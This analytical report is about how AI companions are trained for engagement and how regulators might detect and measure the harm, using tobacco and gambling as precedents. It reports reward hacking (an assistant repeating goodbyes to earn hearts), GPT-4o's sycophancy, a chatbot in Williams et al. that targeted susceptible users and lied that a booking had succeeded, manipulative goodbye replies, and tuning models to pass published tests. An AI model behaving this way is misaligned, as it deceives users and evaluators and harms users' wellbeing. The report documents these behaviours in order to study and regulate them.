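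Manufacturers could lower the machine's reading with ventilated filters, which are wrapped in paper with tiny holes that let in air and dilute each puff. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often cover them with their fingers or lips. Smokers also draw harder than the machine, and *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes* explains that the share of air in a puff usually falls as the flow gets faster. So a ventilated cigarette tends to deliver stronger smoke to a person than to the machine, even with the holes uncovered.

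Suppose, using invented numbers, that a smoking machine takes eight 35 ml puffs from a regular cigarette and measures 1 mg of nicotine and 14 mg of tar. The "light" version uses the same tobacco, but holes in its filter make each of the machine's puffs half air, which halves both measurements. A smoker who switches takes ten 40 ml puffs and covers enough holes to reduce the air to 30%. If the undiluted smoke is equally strong throughout, the smoker still gets 1 mg of nicotine and 14 mg of tar.

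| | Regular, machine | Light, machine | Light, smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puffs | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Size of each puff | 35 ml | 35 ml | 40 ml |
| Air through the holes | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Undiluted smoke | 280 ml | 140 ml | 280 ml |
| Nicotine | 1.0 mg | 0.5 mg | 1.0 mg |
| Tar | 14 mg | 7 mg | 14 mg |

The test shows a 50% reduction, and the smoker gets none. Researchers call this compensation, and the smoker need not notice doing it.

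Philip Morris introduced Marlboro Lights in 1971. Until 2003 every pack carried the words "Lights" and "Lowered Tar & Nicotine", according to *Geanacopoulos v Philip Morris Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2017). Yet in 1975 a company researcher reported that people who usually smoked regular Marlboros "did not achieve any reduction in smoke intake" from Marlboro Lights. In 1977 a marketing report at British American Tobacco recommended work on "consumer reassurance", which claims of low tar and nicotine could provide.

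Health officials knew far less than cigarette companies did. The U.S. Surgeon General (1981) reported that 18 million Americans, a third of all smokers, smoked brands with measured tar yields below 15 mg. Researchers outside the industry had only just begun to describe how smokers blocked the ventilation holes in filters. The American Legacy Foundation (2008) told the FTC that "light" and other low-tar brands made up 83.5% of U.S. cigarette sales by 2005.

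In 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health. The changes may have done harm, because some smokers who might otherwise have quit switched to "light" brands instead. In 2008 the FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance on tar and nicotine ratings.

R.J. Reynolds (2010), asking the Supreme Court to review the racketeering judgment, argued that "light" and "low-tar" labels accurately summarised the official test results. The court declined to hear the case. The company was right about the numbers, which should worry regulators because accurate measurements still misled the public. Manufacturers knew exactly how the test machine would smoke and could design a cigarette to score well on it. Once they did, a low score no longer indicated how much tar a smoker would inhale.

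Manufacturers would have found it harder to design around a measurement taken from smokers. The body turns nicotine into cotinine, so cotinine levels show how much nicotine a person has taken in. *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* notes that in US survey data from 2007 to 2012, these levels did not differ between smokers of high-tar and low-tar brands. Yet the European Union still caps machine-measured tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and manufacturers comply largely by ventilating filters. Companies also got around bans on the word "light" by switching to "smooth" or to paler packs, according to *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations*.

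A regulator of AI companions could easily repeat the FTC's mistake and adopt a test on which scores improve while users' experience stays much the same. If it scored companions for sycophancy on a published set of test conversations, a company could train its chatbot to do well on those without changing how it behaves in others. Users might also compensate, as smokers did, by rephrasing a request until the companion gave the flattering answer they wanted.

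### Nicotine salts in e-cigarettes

Early e-cigarettes mostly used free-base nicotine, which is harsh at high concentrations. In 2014 PAX Labs, the original maker of the Juul e-cigarette, patented a way to make nicotine easier to inhale by mixing it with an acid to form a salt. Juul could then use up to 50 mg of nicotine per millilitre when the average product had 12, according to *Effect of free-base and protonated nicotine on nicotine yield from electronic cigarettes*. *Benzene formation in electronic cigarettes* found almost exactly one molecule of benzoic acid for each molecule of nicotine in the Juul liquid it analysed.

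A small brain-scan study, *E-Cigarette Aerosol Deposition and Disposition of [11C]Nicotine Using Positron Emission Tomography*, compared nicotine salt with free-base nicotine in people using an e-cigarette. The salt peaked in the lungs after about 15 seconds and the free-base form after 35, because more of the free-base nicotine stayed in the upper airways. This is another reason to doubt that more free-base nicotine always means faster delivery.

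Philip Morris had added ammonia, a base, and Juul's maker added an acid, but both were adjusting nicotine's acid-base balance. Juul's maker did this to get more nicotine into a vapour that people could tolerate. A rule against ammonia would not have affected Juul.

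## How a companion is trained for retention and approval, and how to find out

The maker of an AI companion changes how people use it mainly by changing the language model that writes its replies. The ratings used to train the model can push it toward keeping users engaged, as can other models that predict whether a user will keep talking and the tests that decide which version to release. Features outside the conversation, such as notifications and daily rewards, can also increase engagement. Some companies pursue engagement deliberately. Others train only for approval and may get a flattering or clingy chatbot as a side effect.

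### From ratings to a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text. To shape its replies, a company then collects approval signals, meaning users' ratings or choices between replies, or buys similar judgements from paid annotators. It uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. The standard formula turns the scores of two replies into a probability:

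P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B in the same conversation. If the scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A leads by one point, it rises to 73%, and if A leads by two, to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The company then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

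The formula has no term for accuracy or the user's interests. The meaning of a high score depends on who compared the replies and what the company asked them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, so its reward model gives high scores to engaging replies, whether or not they are good for the user.

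### Training on continued conversation

Annotators cost money, but chat logs already record whether the user kept talking. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, made early use of this data, as described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company labelled each past reply by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. The company then trained a small reward model to predict the label. After that, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

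Chai tested three such reward models on new users for 30 days and compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 20% of users would have come back anyway, an increase of 30.3% brings the share to about 26%.

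The model trained to prolong conversations prolonged them most but improved retention least. Avoiding replies that users rejected brought more users back, so some of the gain in retention probably came from better replies, which are harmless. Chai did not measure whether users were better or worse off. The paper also has an "X" in place of some results, and its chatbot was far weaker than current ones.

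Users who have longer conversations may return less often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users of the older chatbot Zo who had the longest sessions had fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, but a regulator who asks a company for either session length or frequency of return should ask for both.

Meta has used similar predictions more recently. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict, among other things, whether a user would reply within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They found these signals noisy, so they kept the annotators' rankings as the main reward and used the two predictions only to select training examples. Meta then compared each new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test on randomly chosen users. Seven of eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of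 depth. A seven-day test cannot show whether people were still glad to be using the product two months later.

### How much weight on return is too much

Suppose a company scores each reply as

score = quality + w × chance of return,

where w is the weight it puts on the user coming back the next day. A user writes that she ought to go to bed. A frank reply agrees and wishes her good night. It has a quality of 0.8 and a 0.40 chance of return. A clinging reply begs her to stay a little longer, and has a quality of 0.6 and a 0.55 chance of return.

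| Weight on return (w) | Frank reply | Clinging reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

The clinging reply starts 0.2 behind the frank one and gains 0.15 on it for each unit of w, the weight on the user's return, so it scores higher once w exceeds 0.2 / 0.15, or about 1.33. Below that, training favours the frank reply, and nobody looking at the chatbot would suspect that return was part of the score.

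A weight below 1.33 is not necessarily safe, because training tries out many replies and might find a less clingy one, with a quality of 0.75 and a 0.50 chance of return. That reply would score higher than the frank one at any weight above 0.5. Chai's app chose among its four candidate replies by predicted engagement alone, which amounts to an infinite weight, limited only by which replies the chatbot generated.

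Meta varied a weight of this kind in its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart emoji. Users did this for about one reply in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, so retention helped determine the reward even though it was not in any formula. The odds that a user was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of replies with hearts on the user's first day was ten percentage points higher.

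The team trained three versions that all gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version trained without them. Their tone became more "bubbly". Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety in Meta's own tests, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

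When training put too much weight on hearts, the assistant began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without providing what it is supposed to measure. A reward for continued conversation would instead have encouraged replies that put off the goodbye. An investigator therefore needs the exact definition of the signal, since "user feedback" could describe either reward.

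### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is the best-known case of approval training going wrong. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

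The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not give the weight of each reward, so outsiders cannot work out how much the ratings contributed.

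OpenAI had evidence of a problem before the release. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it based on those users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". Flattery raises approval, so an A/B test that measures approval can hardly detect flattery as a problem.

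Early ratings can also mislead because the appeal wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted some versions to seek a relationship with the user and others to avoid one. On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging after the first conversation but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A company that trains on first impressions will overestimate how much people want this behaviour.

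### Manipulation of the most susceptible users

Approval training could also produce a chatbot that treats most people well and manipulates a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small chatbot that already had safety training, used a second model to simulate users and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and retrained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds.

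In one setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rated sound advice highly. A minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent, rated encouragement highly instead. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the trained chatbot encouraged their harmful behaviour while still advising everyone else properly.

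An inspector could easily miss this manipulation. In 1,000 conversations with randomly chosen users, about 20 would involve someone from the susceptible 2%, so the other 980 would look fine even if the chatbot manipulated all 20. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this chatbot from the original model.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. They mixed in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, which improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In another setting, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed travel booking had succeeded. When a separate model screened the worst conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began nudging users away from booking.

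No real person took part in these experiments, and real users do not come with a written description of their character. But a companion with a memory may be able to infer a user's character from weeks of conversation. The experiments show that ordinary training on ratings can produce such targeting, but not how often it happens in products.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

People say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. A language model played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a line such as "It's time for me to head out". Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative, for example because it made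 the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose.

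The test doesn't show why the companions replied this way. Chai, whose maker had published its methods for increasing engagement, had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will presumably cling regardless of what the company rewarded. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists training data that expresses a trait as a possible cause, separate from badly chosen objectives. Novels, for example, contain many scenes of people begging each other to stay. An investigator needs the company's records to tell these causes apart.

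De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
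| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The last reply drew about 16 times as many messages as the neutral one, although the paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 14 times. Curiosity explained the extra messages after the "one more thing" reply, and anger played a part in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

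In absolute terms the effect is small, at most 82 seconds in a single paid session, and the study cannot show whether anyone developed a habit. A longer goodbye also doesn't necessarily improve retention. In another experiment, compared with people who read a neutral reply, those who read the guilt-inducing or arm-grabbing reply were much more inclined to stop using such an app, while those who read "one more thing" were not. Competition might therefore discourage guilt-inducing and arm-grabbing replies, but it seems unlikely to discourage "one more thing", the tactic that worked best.

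### Notifications, daily rewards and paid affection

Some of the pressure to return comes from the app around the chatbot. In November 2025, researchers at Trinity College Dublin examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi for *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). One person followed a fixed script in each app, first as a new user, then through all the free features, then as a paying subscriber who cancels. The researchers also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours and recorded the notifications that arrived. Two researchers independently marked the later recordings for dark patterns, interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense.

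They counted 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 concerned missing or misleading information, 100 concerned how the app presented choices, and 89 fell into an open category for anything else. Several were devices for bringing people back:

- Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day.
- Linky and Paradot also paid users in this currency for switching on notifications.
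- The same three apps tracked the "relationship" in levels, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy" with the character.
- In Replika, the character expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it.
- Linky had a game centre that included slot machine games.

When the tester said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied that it would miss them deeply, and Linky's character asked why they would do that.

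Making money was the most common theme among the audit's 276 entries, and many were things like a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross. The audit therefore shouldn't be cited as evidence of 276 tricks to increase engagement. The count also gives a trivial default setting the same weight as a plea not to leave. The researchers disagreed about 12% of the entries in the open category, often over whether a common marketing device was bad enough to include.

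The same group's July policy brief, AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), argues that using known dark patterns is a sufficient sign of the designer's intent. The audit cannot support that claim because it defined a dark pattern "regardless of designer intent". A regulator who only has to prove that the feature exists could rely on the recordings, but one who must prove intent would need internal documents.

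### Where developers stand

Developers have published very different aims. Meta's paper of March 2026 states the goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Nie and colleagues contrast this with assistants that companies build to be knowledgeable and truthful. Meta's paper also describes safety and privacy filters, but each round of training is meant to increase engagement.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, the company committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B results look good. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may be an improvement on counting thumbs-up ratings, but if a company measures satisfaction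 by retention, it is training for engagement again.

A developer can truthfully deny that it trains for time spent and still train on hearts or thumbs-up ratings, which may have much the same effect. An investigator should therefore check any such denial against the company's reward definitions. Newer models' replies tend to be more relationship-seeking, which gives some reason to check. Kirk and colleagues put 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score the replies for this trait on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The researchers did not establish the cause, and a warmer chatbot is not necessarily harmful.

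### What to request, and what to test from outside

Meta's and Chai's papers are useful to regulators partly because they show which records such companies keep. These records are the counterpart of a slot machine's PAR sheets.

| Where engagement enters | Records to request | Test that needs no access |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and reward models | Instructions to annotators, the definition of every reward, and its weight in each version | Score replies to a fixed set of prompts for flattery and relationship-seeking |
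| Predictions of user behaviour | Every behaviour the company predicts, and how it uses the predictions | Say goodbye many times and classify the replies |
| Choice of version | Launch metrics, all A/B results including those for rejected versions, and testers' objections | Run the same script before and after each update |
| Notifications and rewards | Logs of each notification's time, wording and trigger, and what the user did next | Leave the app for set periods and record what arrives |

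The A/B results should cover session length, number of sessions and retention, because the Chai figures show that these can change by very different amounts. The results should also report the heaviest users separately, since an average can hide what happens to a small group. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from one of their charts before publication, so an investigator will probably need legal powers to get such figures.

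An investigator should also ask for a sample of the conversations that earned the highest rewards. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company can test a model on the kinds of conversation used to train it, where targeted manipulation is most likely to show up. Reading a few hundred of these conversations might reveal more than average scores would.

Outsiders can find out some of this by writing pairs of test users who send the same messages but differ in one respect, such as whether they have mentioned being lonely and easily persuaded. If the companion pleads only with the lonely user to stay, the tester has found a difference that random sampling would probably miss. Testers also need enough trials to detect rare manipulation. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 trials, but its true rate could still be up to about 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 manipulative replies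 a day in an app whose users say goodbye 100,000 times a day. Testers should also keep some of their scripts secret, because companies could design companions to pass a known test, as cigarette makers did with the official test for cigarettes.

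## Measuring whether use has become compulsive and harmful

A regulator can use training records to prove that a company optimised a companion for return visits, but those records don't establish whether returning harms users. To judge harm, the regulator has to distinguish compulsive use from merely heavy use, then estimate how many people are affected. Gambling and tobacco researchers have had standard questionnaires for this purpose for decades, and chatbot researchers have begun to adapt them.

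### How gambling and tobacco researchers measure dependence

Population surveys of gambling mostly use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which Canadian researchers published in 2001. It has nine questions about the past 12 months. Four are about behaviour: betting more than one can afford, needing bigger bets for the same excitement, returning to win back losses, and borrowing or selling things to gamble. Five are about consequences: criticism from others, guilt, health problems such as stress, money problems at home, and the feeling that one might have a problem. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always), for a maximum of 27. A score of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 to 7 as moderate risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling.

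Someone who answers "sometimes" to eight of the nine questions scores 8. So does someone who almost always bets more than they can afford, almost always chases losses and has money problems most of the time (3 + 3 + 2). Their situations differ, and a person who scores 7 may need as much help as either of them. The cut-off of 8 is a convention, but it is useful because a government that keeps asking the same questions can see whether the number of people who reach it changes after a new rule.

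For smokers, the usual measure is the Fagerström Test for Nicotine Dependence, which has six questions and a maximum of 10 points. A smoker gets 3 points for lighting up within five minutes of waking and 3 for smoking more than 30 cigarettes a day. Another question is whether the person smokes even when ill in bed. The test has no questions about harm, and none are needed, because cigarettes damage both dependent and casual smokers. Much gambling does no damage, so a gambling questionnaire has to include questions about harm. A questionnaire for AI companions does too, because a test based only on hours of use and how soon after waking a person opened the app would pick out many contented users.

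Once a survey has sorted gamblers by score, researchers can estimate how much of the industry's money comes from those above the cut-off. The Ontario estimate for slot machines was 60%. Australia's Productivity Commission put the figure for gaming machines at about 40% in 2010, and above 20% even on cautious assumptions. The estimates vary so much partly because gamblers remember their spending badly. A companion company could get a more accurate figure by giving a questionnaire to a random sample of users and matching the answers to its records of what each person paid. OpenAI has already done something similar in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which linked users' survey answers to their accounts and compared them with the content of their conversations.

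### Scales for chatbot dependence

Several research groups have published scales for dependence on chatbots, but Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that there is no agreed definition of it. Most studies borrow a definition from research on other behavioural addictions. A common starting point is psychologist Mark Griffiths's list of six signs of addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes growing amounts of time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of their life, and resumes after attempts to quit.

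Psychiatric manuals use a stricter standard for video games. The American manual, DSM-5, proposes a diagnosis of internet gaming disorder for people who meet at least five of nine criteria within 12 months. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months.

Phang and colleagues used the Affective Dependence Scale, which comes from research on emotional dependence between people, and the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Each averages a person's answers to give a score from 1 to 5. Neither has a cut-off as well established as the gambling index's 8, so studies report participants' average scores, which are hard to interpret. A rise in the average from 1.5 to 1.6 could mean a trivial change of a tenth of a point for everyone or a serious change of two points for one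 person in twenty.

The borrowed questions are also hard to apply to companions. Missing a slot machine suggests a compulsion, but people normally miss their friends, and they disagree about whether a companion is more like a friend or a slot machine. A scale for ChatGPT can also give a high score to a programmer who cannot imagine working without it but has never told it anything personal. All these scales rely on people to describe their own behaviour, and people with a compulsion often hide that behaviour or fail to notice it. Usage logs can correct the hours people report, but they don't measure the resulting harm.

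### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used both scales in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, practical or no set topic). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

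The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. Among the 10% of participants who used it most, dependence and problematic use rose significantly and socialising fell.

This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot but let participants choose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. To find out which, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by asking a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for a few weeks.

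Phang and colleagues' account of the same trial is more favourable to voice. They report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after controlling for time spent. But participants chose to spend more time with the voice versions, so a voice user and a text user with equal minutes are probably different sorts of people, and comparing them loses much of the benefit of randomisation. The finding of no difference between the groups is therefore more reliable.

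The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they missed any change before then. More than 60% of those recruited did not finish, and people who found the chatbot dull or upsetting may have been the most likely to leave. The individual differences that predicted dependence had small effects. People who had used companion chatbots before ended the month with higher emotional dependence, with a coefficient of 0.12 on the five-point scale.

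Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect cues such as expressions of affection or requests for support. They followed about 6,000 very heavy users of the voice mode most closely. Even in this group, most people triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over three months, the rates stayed flat or fell for most people and rose for a small number. Of the 4,076 users who answered a survey, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among heavy users.

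OpenAI staff led this work using conversations that outsiders cannot see, and a classifier for affection does not measure compulsion. Still, if emotional use is this concentrated, regulators can learn almost nothing about the people they are worried about from an average over all users. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would have involved over 400,000 people without showing up in the averages.

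### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in drug dependence a person can crave something that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with chatbots in their four-week trial with British adults, and recruited another 1,506 people who had only one conversation. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones after repeated use. Ratings are on 100-point scales, and the health measures are in standard deviations (SD).

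| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

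Over the month, participants liked the chatbots less but showed more signs of wanting them. People at first found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but most of that advantage disappeared, and participants in every group felt less understood over time. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Much of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had talked to it once.

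Kirk and colleagues then classified each participant by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They calculate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person would show this pattern. If the conversations are also about emotional subjects, there would be one extra person for every 11.

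These figures imply that about 25% of people showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot and about 21% with one made deliberately cold. Most of the 23% therefore has little to do with relationship-seeking. Some of it may be noise, since each person gave only four weekly ratings of sadness, and some may be ordinary regret that the study was ending. The researchers also could not observe compulsive use, because they decided when people talked to the chatbot and for roughly how long.

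The results on wellbeing are more solid. The interval for emotional health is narrow and around zero, so a month of relationship-seeking chat is unlikely to do the average adult much good or harm compared with a colder chatbot. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those assigned to politics. This difference is real but tiny, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

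### Sycophancy and the wish to return

A flattering companion could do harm without anyone using it compulsively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the effects of such affirmation in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants.

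In one of these experiments (Cheng et al., 2025 preprint), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, on seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends than the others did. They were also 0.61 points, or 13%, more likely to say they would use the chatbot for similar questions again. The effects on judgement were larger in an experiment where 804 people read about somebody else's conflict and a chatbot's verdict on it.

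The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone because the other chatbot was instructed to find fault, not to give neutral advice. Part of the gap in willingness to return may come from people's dislike of a chatbot that kept telling them they were wrong. "Dependence" in the paper's title also means much less than it does on a gambling or nicotine scale. The preprint bases it on trust and a stated intention to return after a single session, and does not measure whether anyone came back or had trouble staying away.

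The experiments are better evidence of a different harm. A few minutes of agreement made people less inclined to repair a relationship with another person, and they rated the conversation as higher in quality. A questionnaire about compulsive use would miss this harm because it covers only users, who feel well served, and not the people who never get an apology from them.

### What users describe on Reddit

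Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums where people described feeling unable to stop. They found accounts of conflict with the rest of life and of relapse after quitting. They distinguish three types of addiction: escapist role-play, companionship, and the "epistemic rabbit hole", where the lure is knowledge. Users' opinions of what helped them stop differed by type. For example, switching to another activity may work better for role-play. A rule that covered only romantic companions would leave out two of the three types.

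For *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven forums. They used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion, then to look for benefits, harms and Griffiths's six signs of addiction. Changes of mood appeared in 38% of exchanges with companions in the role of a romantic partner, and strong attachment in 15%. Disruption of the person's life was most associated with companions in the roles of "coach" (25% of exchanges) and "guardian" (19%).

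None of these percentages measures how common addiction is among users. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so all their cases describe addictive use. Agarwal and colleagues took most forums whole but kept only popular posts from the largest one. People join a forum about their AI partner because the subject matters to them, and someone who used a companion for a week and forgot about it has no reason to post. One person can also post many times.

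The labels are also unreliable. One user posted about sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and being left "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The language model labeled this exchange with a benefit, a harm and two signs of addiction, but most people newly in love would show the same signs. When human annotators checked a sample of 40 exchanges, the model's accuracy on signs of addiction was 80%, so its labels for the rarer signs could often be wrong.

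### Loneliness and relief from it

According to Gault, Gallup's researchers give three possible reasons why their November 2026 survey of young people found a link between AI friendship and loneliness: lonely people turn to AI, AI changes people's social lives, or some other circumstance explains both. The survey gives some support to the first. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and some of them probably open a chatbot for the same reason.

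The survey is evidence against the idea that AI companions are mainly for the friendless. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if all of the 7% without such a friendship had used a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users.

Experiments can test cause directly, and the short-term results favour companions. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred over a week of use. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were also less lonely after four weeks, but all of them used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether they would have become less lonely anyway. Kirk and colleagues found that the improvement in mood from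 relationship-seeking chatbots shrank over a month. The evidence of benefit is therefore good for a single conversation, fair for a week of use, and lacking for longer periods.

The best-known evidence that companions help in a crisis is the Replika study by Maples and colleagues, in which about 30 of 1,006 users (3%) credited the app with halting their suicidal thoughts. All of them had used the app for more than a month, so the sample left out anyone who had tried it and given up, and the study had no comparison group. But 30 such reports would be hard to dismiss, and forum posts contain similar ones. One Reddit user wrote that a companion had encouraged them to eat and to keep taking their medication through an eating disorder. A trial that randomly withheld support from people in crisis would be hard to justify, so regulators may have to weigh reports like these without ever getting better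 evidence.

A person can use an AI companion compulsively and still get relief from it, as smokers do from cigarettes. But smoking causes the discomfort that the next cigarette relieves, whereas lonely users were often lonely before they started using a companion.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

AI companions resemble cigarettes and slot machines in some ways but not in others. They involve no drug, but that does not rule out addiction. Gambling involves no drug either, and DSM-5 has listed gambling disorder alongside drug addictions since 2013.

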